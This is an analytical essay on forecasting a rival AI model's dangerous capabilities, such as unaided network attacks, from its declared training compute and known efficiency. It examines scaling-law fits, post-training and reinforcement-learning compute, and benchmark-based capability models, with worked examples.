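# Predicting specific dangerous AI capabilities from training compute when efficiency is known

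## The question and the terms it uses

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It has become the usual outside measure of an AI system's likely power, because models of the same design tend to improve as their developers use more of it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that the figure is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a third party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, already attach duties to it. It is much less clear what the figure implies about a particular dangerous skill, which is usually what worries a government about a rival's AI.

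### A declared training run

Suppose two states have agreed to report their large training runs to each other, and one declares a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose also that the second state accepts this figure as true and knows exactly how efficiently the first turns compute into capability. The second state wants to know whether the trained model can attack a computer network unaided, meaning it can get in, move from machine to machine and reach the target without a human supplying any of the steps.

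The size is realistic. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, that report, which synthesizes the scientific evidence, estimated that the largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. An honest declaration is also fair to assume, up to a point. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes two ways to calculate a run's compute, one from the hardware and one from the size of the model and its training data, and a verifier can check that the two agree. Detecting undeclared runs is a separate problem. Exact knowledge of efficiency is a much less realistic assumption, since no government is likely to have it. But if the declaration is honest and efficiency is known exactly, any remaining uncertainty comes from the link between compute and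 skill, and better information about the run's inputs would not remove it.

### The terms

Training happens in stages, so a definition of "training compute" must specify which stages count. A developer first trains a model to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), then trains it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because later fine-tuning typically added only about 1% to the total. A year later, Erben and colleagues preferred to count, by default, all computation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters. For simplicity, the calculations below assume that the whole declared figure is pre-training compute.

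Efficiency is how much capability a developer gets per unit of training compute, relative to a stated reference recipe that covers the model's architecture, data and training method. One can express it as a multiplier. For example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compares two rules for dividing a compute budget between a bigger model and more text, one from 2020 and the "Chinchilla" rule from 2022. The Chinchilla rule matched the best loss under the 2020 rule with 1.75 times less compute at the scale of GPT-2 (a small 2019 model) and 4 times less at the scale of PaLM (a very large 2022 model from Google). Because the multiplier changed with the size of the run, "exactly known" has to mean known at the size in question.

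Effective compute is the compute the reference recipe would need to get the same result, which equals training compute multiplied by efficiency. At an efficiency of 4, the declared run would have an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The arithmetic below sets efficiency to 1, so declared and effective compute are equal. The "same result" must be on a particular measure, and Heim and Koessler point out that effective compute indicates danger only as well as that measure does.

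Loss is the most common such measure. It is a model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and lower is better. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16% on the correct token.

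A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, scored the same way for every model. General capability is a single score that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. A threshold skill is a specific dangerous ability that would trigger a rule, a treaty duty or a developer's own safeguards if a model had it. In the opening case, the threshold skill is the unaided network attack.

A forecast of such a skill can yield two quite different numbers. The central estimate is the most likely level of the skill, given what the forecaster knows. The safe upper bound is a level that the skill has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. For example, a model might most probably complete a third of the steps of an attack but have a one-in-ten chance of completing all of them. The central estimate is then a third of the steps, and the safe upper bound at 5% is the whole attack, because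 the model would have at least a 10% chance of exceeding any lower level.

### Four inferences

Getting from the declaration to an answer takes four inferences:

1. From effective compute, the other state infers the model's loss.
2. From the loss, it infers general capability.
3. From general capability, it infers the specific skill. Models with equal general scores still differ on any one skill, and the size of that difference is the residual scatter.
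4. From the skill, it infers whether the model crosses the threshold. For a network attack the threshold is end-to-end success, meaning every step and not just some of them.

Heim and Koessler describe a similar chain, from compute to loss to capabilities to risk, and write that "none of these three correlations are perfect". Risk also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well its targets defend themselves. The state in the opening case has asked only about capabilities.

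Some forecasters leave out loss and fit benchmark results directly to compute. For example, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, treat efficiency as the rate at which a family of models converts training compute into capability scores. This combines the inference from compute to loss with the inference from loss to benchmark results, but does not remove the error in either. Loss is still worth treating separately, because researchers understand its relation to compute better than they understand any later step in the prediction.

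### From compute to loss

The classic statement of that relation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because natural text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula describes the 2022 training recipe, and the value of E is specific to the text on which the researchers measured loss.

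Compute enters through the product of the two quantities: C ≈ 6ND. Reading a token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass that adjusts the parameters costs twice as much again. For a fixed budget C, then, a bigger model means less text. One substitutes D = C/(6N) into the formula and looks for the N with the lowest loss, a derivation that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out in full. At the minimum αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so both penalties shrink together as the budget grows, and the best achievable loss takes a simple form:

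L = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is a constant computed from the others. With the published numbers, γ is about 0.15, so ten times more compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above E, at any scale. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) found that the best loss after careful tuning at each size fits a saturating curve of this shape fairly well.

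At 10²⁵ FLOP, the published constants give a model of about 117 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.070, its text penalty is 0.085, and its loss is 1.845. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the two penalties total 0.109 and the loss is 1.799. The declared run, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would reach a loss of 1.775.

These constants contain a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published plot, refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They attributed the discrepancy partly to rounding in the original paper, which mattered most for β (0.2849 in the source files, 0.28 in print). The fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, as the original team confirmed.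 The refit has independent support, because it implies about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train their own main model, whereas their printed formula implies around 70.

| Loss of a compute-optimal run | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original constants, as printed | 1.845 | 1.799 | 1.775 |
| Original constants, unrounded | 1.838 | 1.795 | 1.772 |
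| Corrected constants | 1.912 | 1.880 | 1.864 |

The corrected curve falls by 0.032 over the first tenfold increase in compute, and the printed curve falls by 0.046. The two curves are 0.07 to 0.09 apart, which is more than either fall. In the corrected fit, the standard error on E alone is 0.03, about as large as that curve's fall. The curves are also extrapolated a long way, because the experiments in which Hoffmann and colleagues held the budget fixed and varied the model size stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the declared run is more than 160,000 times larger.

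A small error in predicted loss becomes a very large error in compute when someone uses the curve to estimate the compute needed for a given loss. On the corrected curve, a loss of 1.864 takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the printed curve it takes less than 5 × 10²⁴, about a hundredth as much. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) shows that the problem goes beyond one faulty fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, fitted the same formula by the standard method, and then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest run, the estimates of compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Some of this difference came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best possible one by between 2% and 180%. But on synthetic data, even two fits within 1%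 of the optimum differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei propose an algorithm that computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the loss predicted by every near-best fit, valid as long as the formula has the right shape.

So in the opening case we have to assume that the other state knows more than an efficiency multiplier. If it knows that its rival is exactly twice as efficient as the reference recipe, but has only an estimate of the reference recipe's curve, it still doesn't know the declared model's loss. Suppose it also knows the curve, and can calculate that loss to three decimal places.

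### What a known loss leaves open

Predicting a model's test loss from its training compute reveals little about its ability to attack networks. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes test loss as falling "smoothly, monotonically, and predictably" with compute, data and parameters, and the worked numbers fit that description. With the printed constants, increasing compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right next token from 15.8% to 16.5%. That change does not show when a model learns to do any particular thing.

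A difference of a few hundredths in loss can accompany a clear gain in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues compared their model Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier model four times its size trained with about the same compute. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, an improvement of more than 7% over Gopher. The loss formula gives a difference of only about 0.06 between the two models with the printed constants and 0.03 with the corrected ones, roughly the reduction in loss from a tenfold increase in compute at 10²⁵. The formula doesn't convert loss into test scores, so a forecaster has to work out that relationship by testing models.

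Overall loss can hide changes in specific abilities because it weighs every token of ordinary text equally, and very little ordinary text has to do with breaking into networks. Suppose one token in ten thousand does, and a new model's loss on those tokens drops by 2, an enormous improvement. The overall loss then drops by 0.0002, which is less than a hundredth of the fall from a tenfold increase in compute and far too small to notice. A model could become much better at writing attack code, or fail to improve at it, without visibly affecting the overall loss. Heim and Koessler also note that larger models have at times done worse on some tasks, and that abilities can jump, or seem to jump, while loss declines gradually.

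Loss also describes a model only at the end of pre-training, and developers now obtain much of a model's ability afterwards. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that over 2025 the best systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by experts in over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take specialists hours or days. Those gains came largely without larger training runs. Erben and colleagues judge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, citing extra computation when a model answers, training text written by other models, and methods in which a model learns from its own attempts. In the opening case, all such gains have to count as efficiency, but an efficiency figure measured on loss would miss most of them, even if the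 other state knew that figure exactly.

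## What it means to know a developer's efficiency

The value of an efficiency multiplier depends on how one measures capability, so a state that "knows its rival's efficiency exactly" could know any of three different things.

### Loss, general capability or every skill

It could know a loss multiplier, which compares the rival's recipe with the reference recipe by loss alone. The figures of 1.75 and 4 for the Chinchilla rule are examples.

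It could instead know a general-capability multiplier, which compares the two recipes using a single score across many benchmarks. This multiplier includes gains from post-training to the extent that the benchmarks measure them.

A forecaster might know a separate efficiency multiplier for every skill, including unaided network attacks. It could then multiply the rival's training compute by that number and look up the rival's level in the reference recipe's record on network attacks. But somebody first has to measure the multiplier. A tester would run the rival's model on attack tasks, record its success rate, find how much compute the reference recipe needs to match that rate, and divide that amount by the rival's compute. The success rate already shows how capable the model is at network attacks, and the remaining steps only express that result in terms of compute.

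In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported a gap of this sort in its *Data Insights*. Open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) trailed closed ones by six to seven months on an index of cyber benchmarks. Epoch measured this gap in time rather than compute, but could only find it by scoring the models on cyber tasks.

Knowing every skill multiplier therefore assumes the answer, and there is something left to forecast only if the second state knows the loss multiplier or the general-capability multiplier. (The statistical model of Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto lies in between, because it lets efficiency differ by broad dimension of capability.)

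*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why most rules based on compute rely on loss. Scaling laws forecast loss from a run's inputs, and loss correlates reasonably well with practical abilities, so a regulator can roughly predict what a new model will do. Caputo thought this had been true for several years but was ceasing to be true as developers found other ways to improve their models.

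### Two developers with equal compute and equal loss

Two hypothetical developers, A and B, each use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training, and their models have the same loss on the same general text. Code and security material makes up 10% of A's training text and 30% of B's.

A small advantage on code is enough to make the two models' overall losses equal. Ordinary text made up 70% of B's training data and 90% of A's, so B's model should predict ordinary text slightly worse. With the original Hoffmann constants, and on the pessimistic assumption that code teaches a model nothing about ordinary prose, its loss on ordinary text is higher by less than 0.004. If one token in thirty of the test text is code, a loss on code about 0.1 lower than A's makes up the difference.

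The second state has the same compute figure and loss multiplier for both developers, so its forecasts for them must also be the same. But B's model has had three times as much training on material relevant to breaking into a network, so the forecast can be right for both only if the extra training makes no difference.

The general-capability multiplier is of limited help because it can miss differences in specific skills. Suppose the two models also have equal general scores, because B's model does better on programming benchmarks and worse on law and history. The forecasts are again identical. To some extent, a model that gets much better at code also gets better at most other things, so part of B's advantage would show in its general score. One can measure how closely skills improve together across many models, but a developer can deliberately improve some skills more than others.

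In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford deliberately made models less efficient in medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using a classifier to find medical tokens and exclude them from training. They then estimated how much compute a model trained on the unfiltered text would need to match each filtered model's loss on medical articles. For the largest model, it was about one seven-thousandth of the compute the filtered model used. After further training on question answering, the filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Relative to unfiltered training, the same recipe therefore had an efficiency of about 1/7000 in medicine and close to 1 in most other subjects.

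The result is a limited guide to A and B. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in because their models were too small to show any dangerous ability. They also removed a subject from the training data, whereas B added more of one, and extra text on a subject the data already covers should move the multiplier much less. Still, the slowdown grew with model size, which is a problem for a state that hopes to measure a skill multiplier on its rival's last model and apply it to the next one.

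Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a commercial example of a developer adding training material. Cursor, which makes programming software, took Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and continued its pre-training on mostly code. Cursor then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model's score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on a benchmark Cursor built from its own engineers' requests; from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks; and from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of software bugs to fix. However, Moonshot reports that the original model scored 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual with different agent software, which would reduce that gain to 0.7 points.

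Cursor added compute, so the totals aren't equal. The company also designed the first benchmark and trained the model for the environment in which it runs. But all three tests concern programming, and the same extra training raised one score by 25 points and another by at most 9, so a single multiplier probably can't describe the gains even within one field.

### What a single total leaves out

In the thought experiment, all the compute went to pre-training. Real totals combine several kinds of computation, and a FLOP of one kind can add much more ability than a FLOP of another. Writers from Epoch AI and from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argued this in a joint 2025 article. They noted that pre-training was 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so it mattered little then how one treated the rest.

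The article's main examples come from reinforcement learning for reasoning. A developer gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, and the model learns to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model run at the setting that uses the most computation, and follows the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero from the start to the end of its reinforcement learning.

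| Comparison | Benchmark | Before | After | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1-high | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% | Probably under 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training |
| GPT-4o and o1-high | MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% | As above |
| R1-Zero over 8,000 training steps | AIME 2024 (a school mathematics contest) | 10% | 71% | About a fifth of its base model's pre-training |

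According to the article's notes, the compute figure for o1-high is a guess. OpenAI has not published it, and it isn't certain that o1-high started from GPT-4o. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of o1-high's extra training from the effect of using more computation for each answer. The R1-Zero comparison is cleaner because it is between a model and its own earlier state, and there is no such warning about its compute figure in the article.

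According to the same source, the extra compute would have barely changed GPT-4o's scores if OpenAI had spent it on more pre-training. This is consistent with the loss formula, in which 10% more pre-training compute at 10²⁵ FLOP lowers the loss by about 0.002.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model trained with less total compute more capable than one trained with more. Until reasoning methods arrived around September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Those methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and keep the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training with the same post-training.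 Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is rough, based on limited data, and varies with the benchmark.

OpenAI could not easily apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because that would have taken more experiments, data and time than it had. Instead, it applied them as far as it could to a smaller model, which became GPT-5. GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at useful tasks such as coding and search, so ranking the two by total compute would have put them in the wrong order.

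Comparing losses would not have corrected the mistake. OpenAI has since published the pre-training losses of its models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers use such figures to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they were released almost three years apart. He attributes most of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training, which a loss multiplier doesn't measure.

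The numbers may not be exact. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. Mowshowitz notes that developers cut text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their losses aren't directly comparable. A loss multiplier between two rival states would have the same problem.

A developer's compute total may leave out some of the compute behind a model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The joint article by Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Most rules count only the student's training run, although the teacher's abilities limit what the student can learn. Two students trained with the same compute can therefore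 have quite different skills.

The AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, but the former US executive order on AI did not. Microsoft's phi-4 trained on synthetic data from GPT-4o, and generating that data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training phi-4. Neither rule counts the compute for reward models, which grade a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

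Finally, a model uses compute when it runs. It can do more without extra training if it works longer on a problem or has access to a code editor and a web browser. The joint article's example is OpenAI's o3, which scored much higher with tools than without.

### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning initially used very little compute, so for a while developers could increase it enormously without adding much to the total. If it begins at a hundredth of pre-training compute, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total. Epoch AI and its co-authors estimated that reinforcement learning compute grew about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. From that starting point and at those rates, the two would be equal after roughly seven to fourteen months. Further growth would then add heavily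 to total compute, and Epoch did not expect the pace to last much beyond a year.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that reinforcement learning's share of training compute has become large, though it doesn't include a figure for the biggest developers. The industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the major capability gains were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning. Cursor claims in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that 85% of the model's compute went to additional training and reinforcement learning, again starting from Kimi K2.5. If that total includes the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor added almost six times as much. The 85% is Cursor's own figure for its product, and it combines reinforcement learning with continued pre-training.

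ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* goes further and attributes the whole improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, and from Anthropic's Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, to post-training on an unchanged base model. If that is right, each pair is a real example of developers A and B, with the same pre-training compute and loss but different skills.

The second state also cannot work out the split by assuming that its rival divides compute in the best way, because researchers disagree about what that is. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the question with small chess models, since chess puzzles have checkable answers and the models take little compute to train. They pre-trained the models on human games, taught them to write out candidate lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. For a model of 20 million parameters,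 the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which analyzes a much simplified pipeline mathematically, finds that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, and that pre-training always takes the largest part.

Shen and colleagues also have the best evidence in favour of forecasting from loss. In their experiments, a model's pre-training loss predicted its puzzle score after a given amount of reinforcement learning. While the gains last, they describe the score with a straight line:

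R(C) = R_ref + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R_ref is the score at a reference amount C_ref, and B is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in C. B was larger for models with more pre-training. The researchers saw the same pattern in a billion-parameter model they trained on mathematical text. In a small experiment, Cursor found that lower loss on its code went with higher reward after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning.

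So loss can predict a skill, but in each of these cases the loss was measured in the same field as the skill. The chess loss was on chess games, and Cursor's was on its own code. The reinforcement learning was also of the same kind throughout, on tasks from that field. The second state has a loss on general text and doesn't know which tasks its rival's model was trained on. The straight line must flatten somewhere, and Shen and colleagues could not reliably find the ceiling because most of their runs stopped well before it.

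The apparent return also depends on how success is measured. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning greatly improved the chance that a model solved a puzzle on the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts was right. More pre-training could increase that second probability more. But Cursor saw both measures rise in its coding model. An attacker who can try many times without detection cares about the best of many attempts, so the same FLOP of reinforcement learning could help them a lot or very little.

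### If the declaration listed every stage

The rival could make its declaration more detailed. It could report its pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data separately, include the teacher's compute, and state an efficiency for each. The second state could then tell a GPT-4.5 from a GPT-5 and see when a developer had moved most of its effort into reinforcement learning.

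One accounting difficulty is that a verifier checking a declaration against hardware has to convert chip time into FLOP, at a rate that differs by stage. In its 2026 estimates of research spending, Epoch AI assumes that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5% to 20%, because generating attempts uses chips less fully. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips, but that doesn't help much unless the verifier also knows how long each stage ran.

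The stages may not stay separate. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes a method that mixes ordinary training text into reinforcement learning updates. The method gave better accuracy than separate stages at small and large budgets, so developers have a reason to adopt it. If they do, a declaration would need a rule for dividing a single computation between two headings.

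Even a clean figure for one stage of training reflects several choices about how to use compute. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating attempts, updating the model and grading the attempts. With a fixed total, a developer that chooses a bigger model has to generate fewer attempts or make fewer updates, and the results depend on that choice. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report the split along with the total.

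The larger problem is that FLOP by stage still doesn't show what subject a model was trained on. Suppose A and B each declare 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning. Their declarations would be identical even if A trained its model on mathematics and B rewarded its model for breaking into simulated computer networks. B could plausibly buy the environments for this training. According to ChinaTalk, American data companies already sell reinforcement learning environments to Chinese developers, and developers use such environments to make models excel in particular fields, including cyber.

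The rival could also declare the subject matter, down to the list of environments, but that would reveal most of its training recipe, which few states or companies would agree to. The second state would still need to know how much network-attack skill that much reinforcement learning on those environments produces, starting from that base model. This is B in the straight line above, which Shen and colleagues obtained by training the models and scoring them. The second state could do the same with its own copy of the recipe, at considerable expense, or ask to test the rival's model.

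A declaration made at the end of training cannot include the compute that people will later use to run the model. Whoever runs the model decides how long it works on a target and how many times it tries, and can change both without a new training run to declare.

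## General capability and the skills around it

A state that knows its rival's general-capability multiplier can place the rival's model on a single scale of ability, but it still has to infer a specific skill from that general score.

### Why one score can summarise many benchmarks

Benchmarks on very different subjects rank models in much the same order. A model that beats another at school mathematics usually beats it at common-sense questions and programming too. Charles Spearman observed a similar pattern in people in 1904. Pupils who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that one general ability contributed to performance on all of them.

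Principal component analysis measures how closely benchmark scores move together. It starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation between models, and each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. If one ability determined every score, the first component would explain nearly all the variation.

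Ruan and colleagues applied this method to 77 base models, which are models that have only been pre-trained, from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in roughly the same way at different sizes, such as Meta's Llama-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Some families specialised in code. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, science, common sense (in English and in several languages), truthfulness, school mathematics and programming. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

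### From compute to a task score

Three equations connect these components to compute on one side and to a new task on the other. Their letters are unrelated to those in the loss formula. The first equation starts from compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

C_m is the training compute of model m, which belongs to family f. S_m lists the model's scores on three capability components. ν_f and θ_f also have one entry per component. ν_f sets the family's starting level, and θ_f sets how much the score changes as compute grows. Within a family, the first component followed this straight line closely (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), and the other two followed it less closely.

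The second equation connects the capabilities to ordinary benchmarks:

B_im ≈ γ_i · S_m

B_im is the model's error on benchmark i, and γ_i is a list of weights for how much each capability counts there. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The equation can also be used to calculate S_m from a model's benchmark results without knowing its compute. This let the researchers include GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published.

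The third equation predicts the task of interest:

E_m ≈ h σ(β · S_m + α), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

E_m is the model's error on that task, β is another list of weights and α is a constant. The factor h, between 0.8 and 1, accounts for what a model can score by guessing, and was 1 in most fits. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1, so the prediction can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The curve is steep in the middle, so a small gain in capability there changes the score a lot.

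The equations also give a way to express any model's ability as compute. Write P_m for β · S_m + α, the quantity inside the curve. In a reference family, P rises in a straight line with log compute, P = w log C + b, and one can fit w and b from that family's models. For any other model, one then asks how much compute the reference family would need to reach the same P:

log C̄_m = (P_m − b) / w

C̄_m is the model's compute in "FLOP of the reference family", for which Ruan and colleagues chose Llama-2. It is a form of effective compute, but it differs for every task because β does. The same model can be equivalent to one amount of Llama-2 compute at arithmetic and another at answering questions in Persian.

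### How the predictions held up

To test the method, the researchers fitted it on weak models and predicted the scores of strong ones. The fitting set was the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP), and the other 30 models had used more. The researchers chose four tasks that earlier work had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. An ability is called emergent if weaker models lack it and stronger ones have it, so that weaker models' scores don't predict it, though researchers dispute whether such abilities appear abruptly. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of the original, because small models had already come close to perfect scores, and removed the school mathematics benchmark from the inputs.

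The capability scores predicted where performance would rise sharply, even when fitted mostly to models that did poorly. Raw FLOP did far worse, both at fitting the weak models and at predicting the strong ones. But this comparison understates how well a forecaster who knows efficiency could predict from compute, because raw FLOP treats all model families as equally efficient. Ruan and colleagues think this probably explains most of its failure.

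They also made predictions from compute within a single family. This is much closer to the opening case, because models trained with the same recipe have roughly the same efficiency. They tested Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family on two non-arithmetic tasks and Meta's OPT family on two arithmetic tasks. In each family, the extrapolation was accurate on one task and failed on the other. They concluded that such forecasts typically need at least five models from the family and depend heavily on the set-up.

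Training compute predicted average performance across tasks better than performance on individual tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, training FLOP gave reasonable predictions of the combined score, possibly because averaging over many tasks cancels out their peculiarities. That averaging doesn't help a government that is worried about one task, such as attacking networks.

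Attacking a network takes many steps, so results on agent tasks, in which a model acts over many rounds, matter more here than results on arithmetic. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of such tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top 10% of models on each. They accurately predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on AgentBoard, from much weaker models, but these are only three results. When they instead held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low, and underestimating is the dangerous error for a government.

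The preregistered check is stronger evidence, because the researchers could not have tuned their fits to it. They published their fitted equations in May 2024 and then collected 20 models released by 1 September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than 400 times as much compute as Llama-2-7B. The equations accurately predicted the new models' scores on the emergent tasks. They were "a bit off" on school mathematics without written-out reasoning, though still better than predictions based on compute.

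The method also needs some models that can already do the task. When the researchers moved to newer and harder benchmarks, they left out two on which hardly any open model had scored above a trivial level. For two others, they raised the compute limit on the fitting set to get enough useful scores. If no model outside the rival's laboratory has shown a dangerous skill, the method would have no useful scores to fit.

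### What the second state would have to know

In all the successful tests, the forecaster had the strong model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. The method predicts a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones and doesn't use training compute, so a forecaster can't apply it to a rival's model if the rival declares only the training FLOP.

The second state could try to get round this by using the first equation to calculate S_m from the declared compute. It would need θ_f and ν_f, which are three numbers each, so "exactly known efficiency" would mean knowing six numbers for the rival's recipe. A single general multiplier at best gives the position on the first component. To find the other numbers, the second state would have to test several of the rival's earlier models on the full set of benchmarks and then assume that the rival had not changed its recipe.

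A model's position on the other components matters for agent tasks. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had the largest weight in the published fits for AgentBench and AgentBoard. In the AgentBoard fit, scoring 15 points higher on HumanEval, with everything else equal, would raise a predicted success rate from 30% to about 41%.

### Two models with equal general scores

Two base models in the published data illustrate the problem: Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, and Qwen1.5-32B, from Alibaba. They are almost the same size and used similar amounts of compute. Their average scores on the six non-programming benchmarks in the table of scores differ by less than one point. The averages, predictions and conversions below are calculated from the scores and fitted weights of Ruan and colleagues.

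| | Yi-34B | Qwen1.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Average of six non-programming benchmarks | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 26.8% | 42.1% |
| Predicted score, two-digit multiplication | 84% | 93% |
| Llama-2 equivalent, two-digit multiplication | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Llama-2 equivalent, school mathematics | 8.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

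Qwen solved over 50% more programming problems than Yi, though a forecaster with only the general average would predict the same score for both models, or a slightly higher one for Yi. The difference carries over to other tasks through the fitted weights. For multiplication, P is 1.68 for Yi and 2.60 for Qwen, and almost all of the gap comes from HumanEval, which has a weight of 6.52 in that fit.

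The last two rows show why one efficiency figure is not enough. Relative to Llama-2, Yi's efficiency is about 0.95 at multiplication and 1.4 at school mathematics, while Qwen's is about 2.0 and 1.8. No single multiplier for either model fits both tasks.

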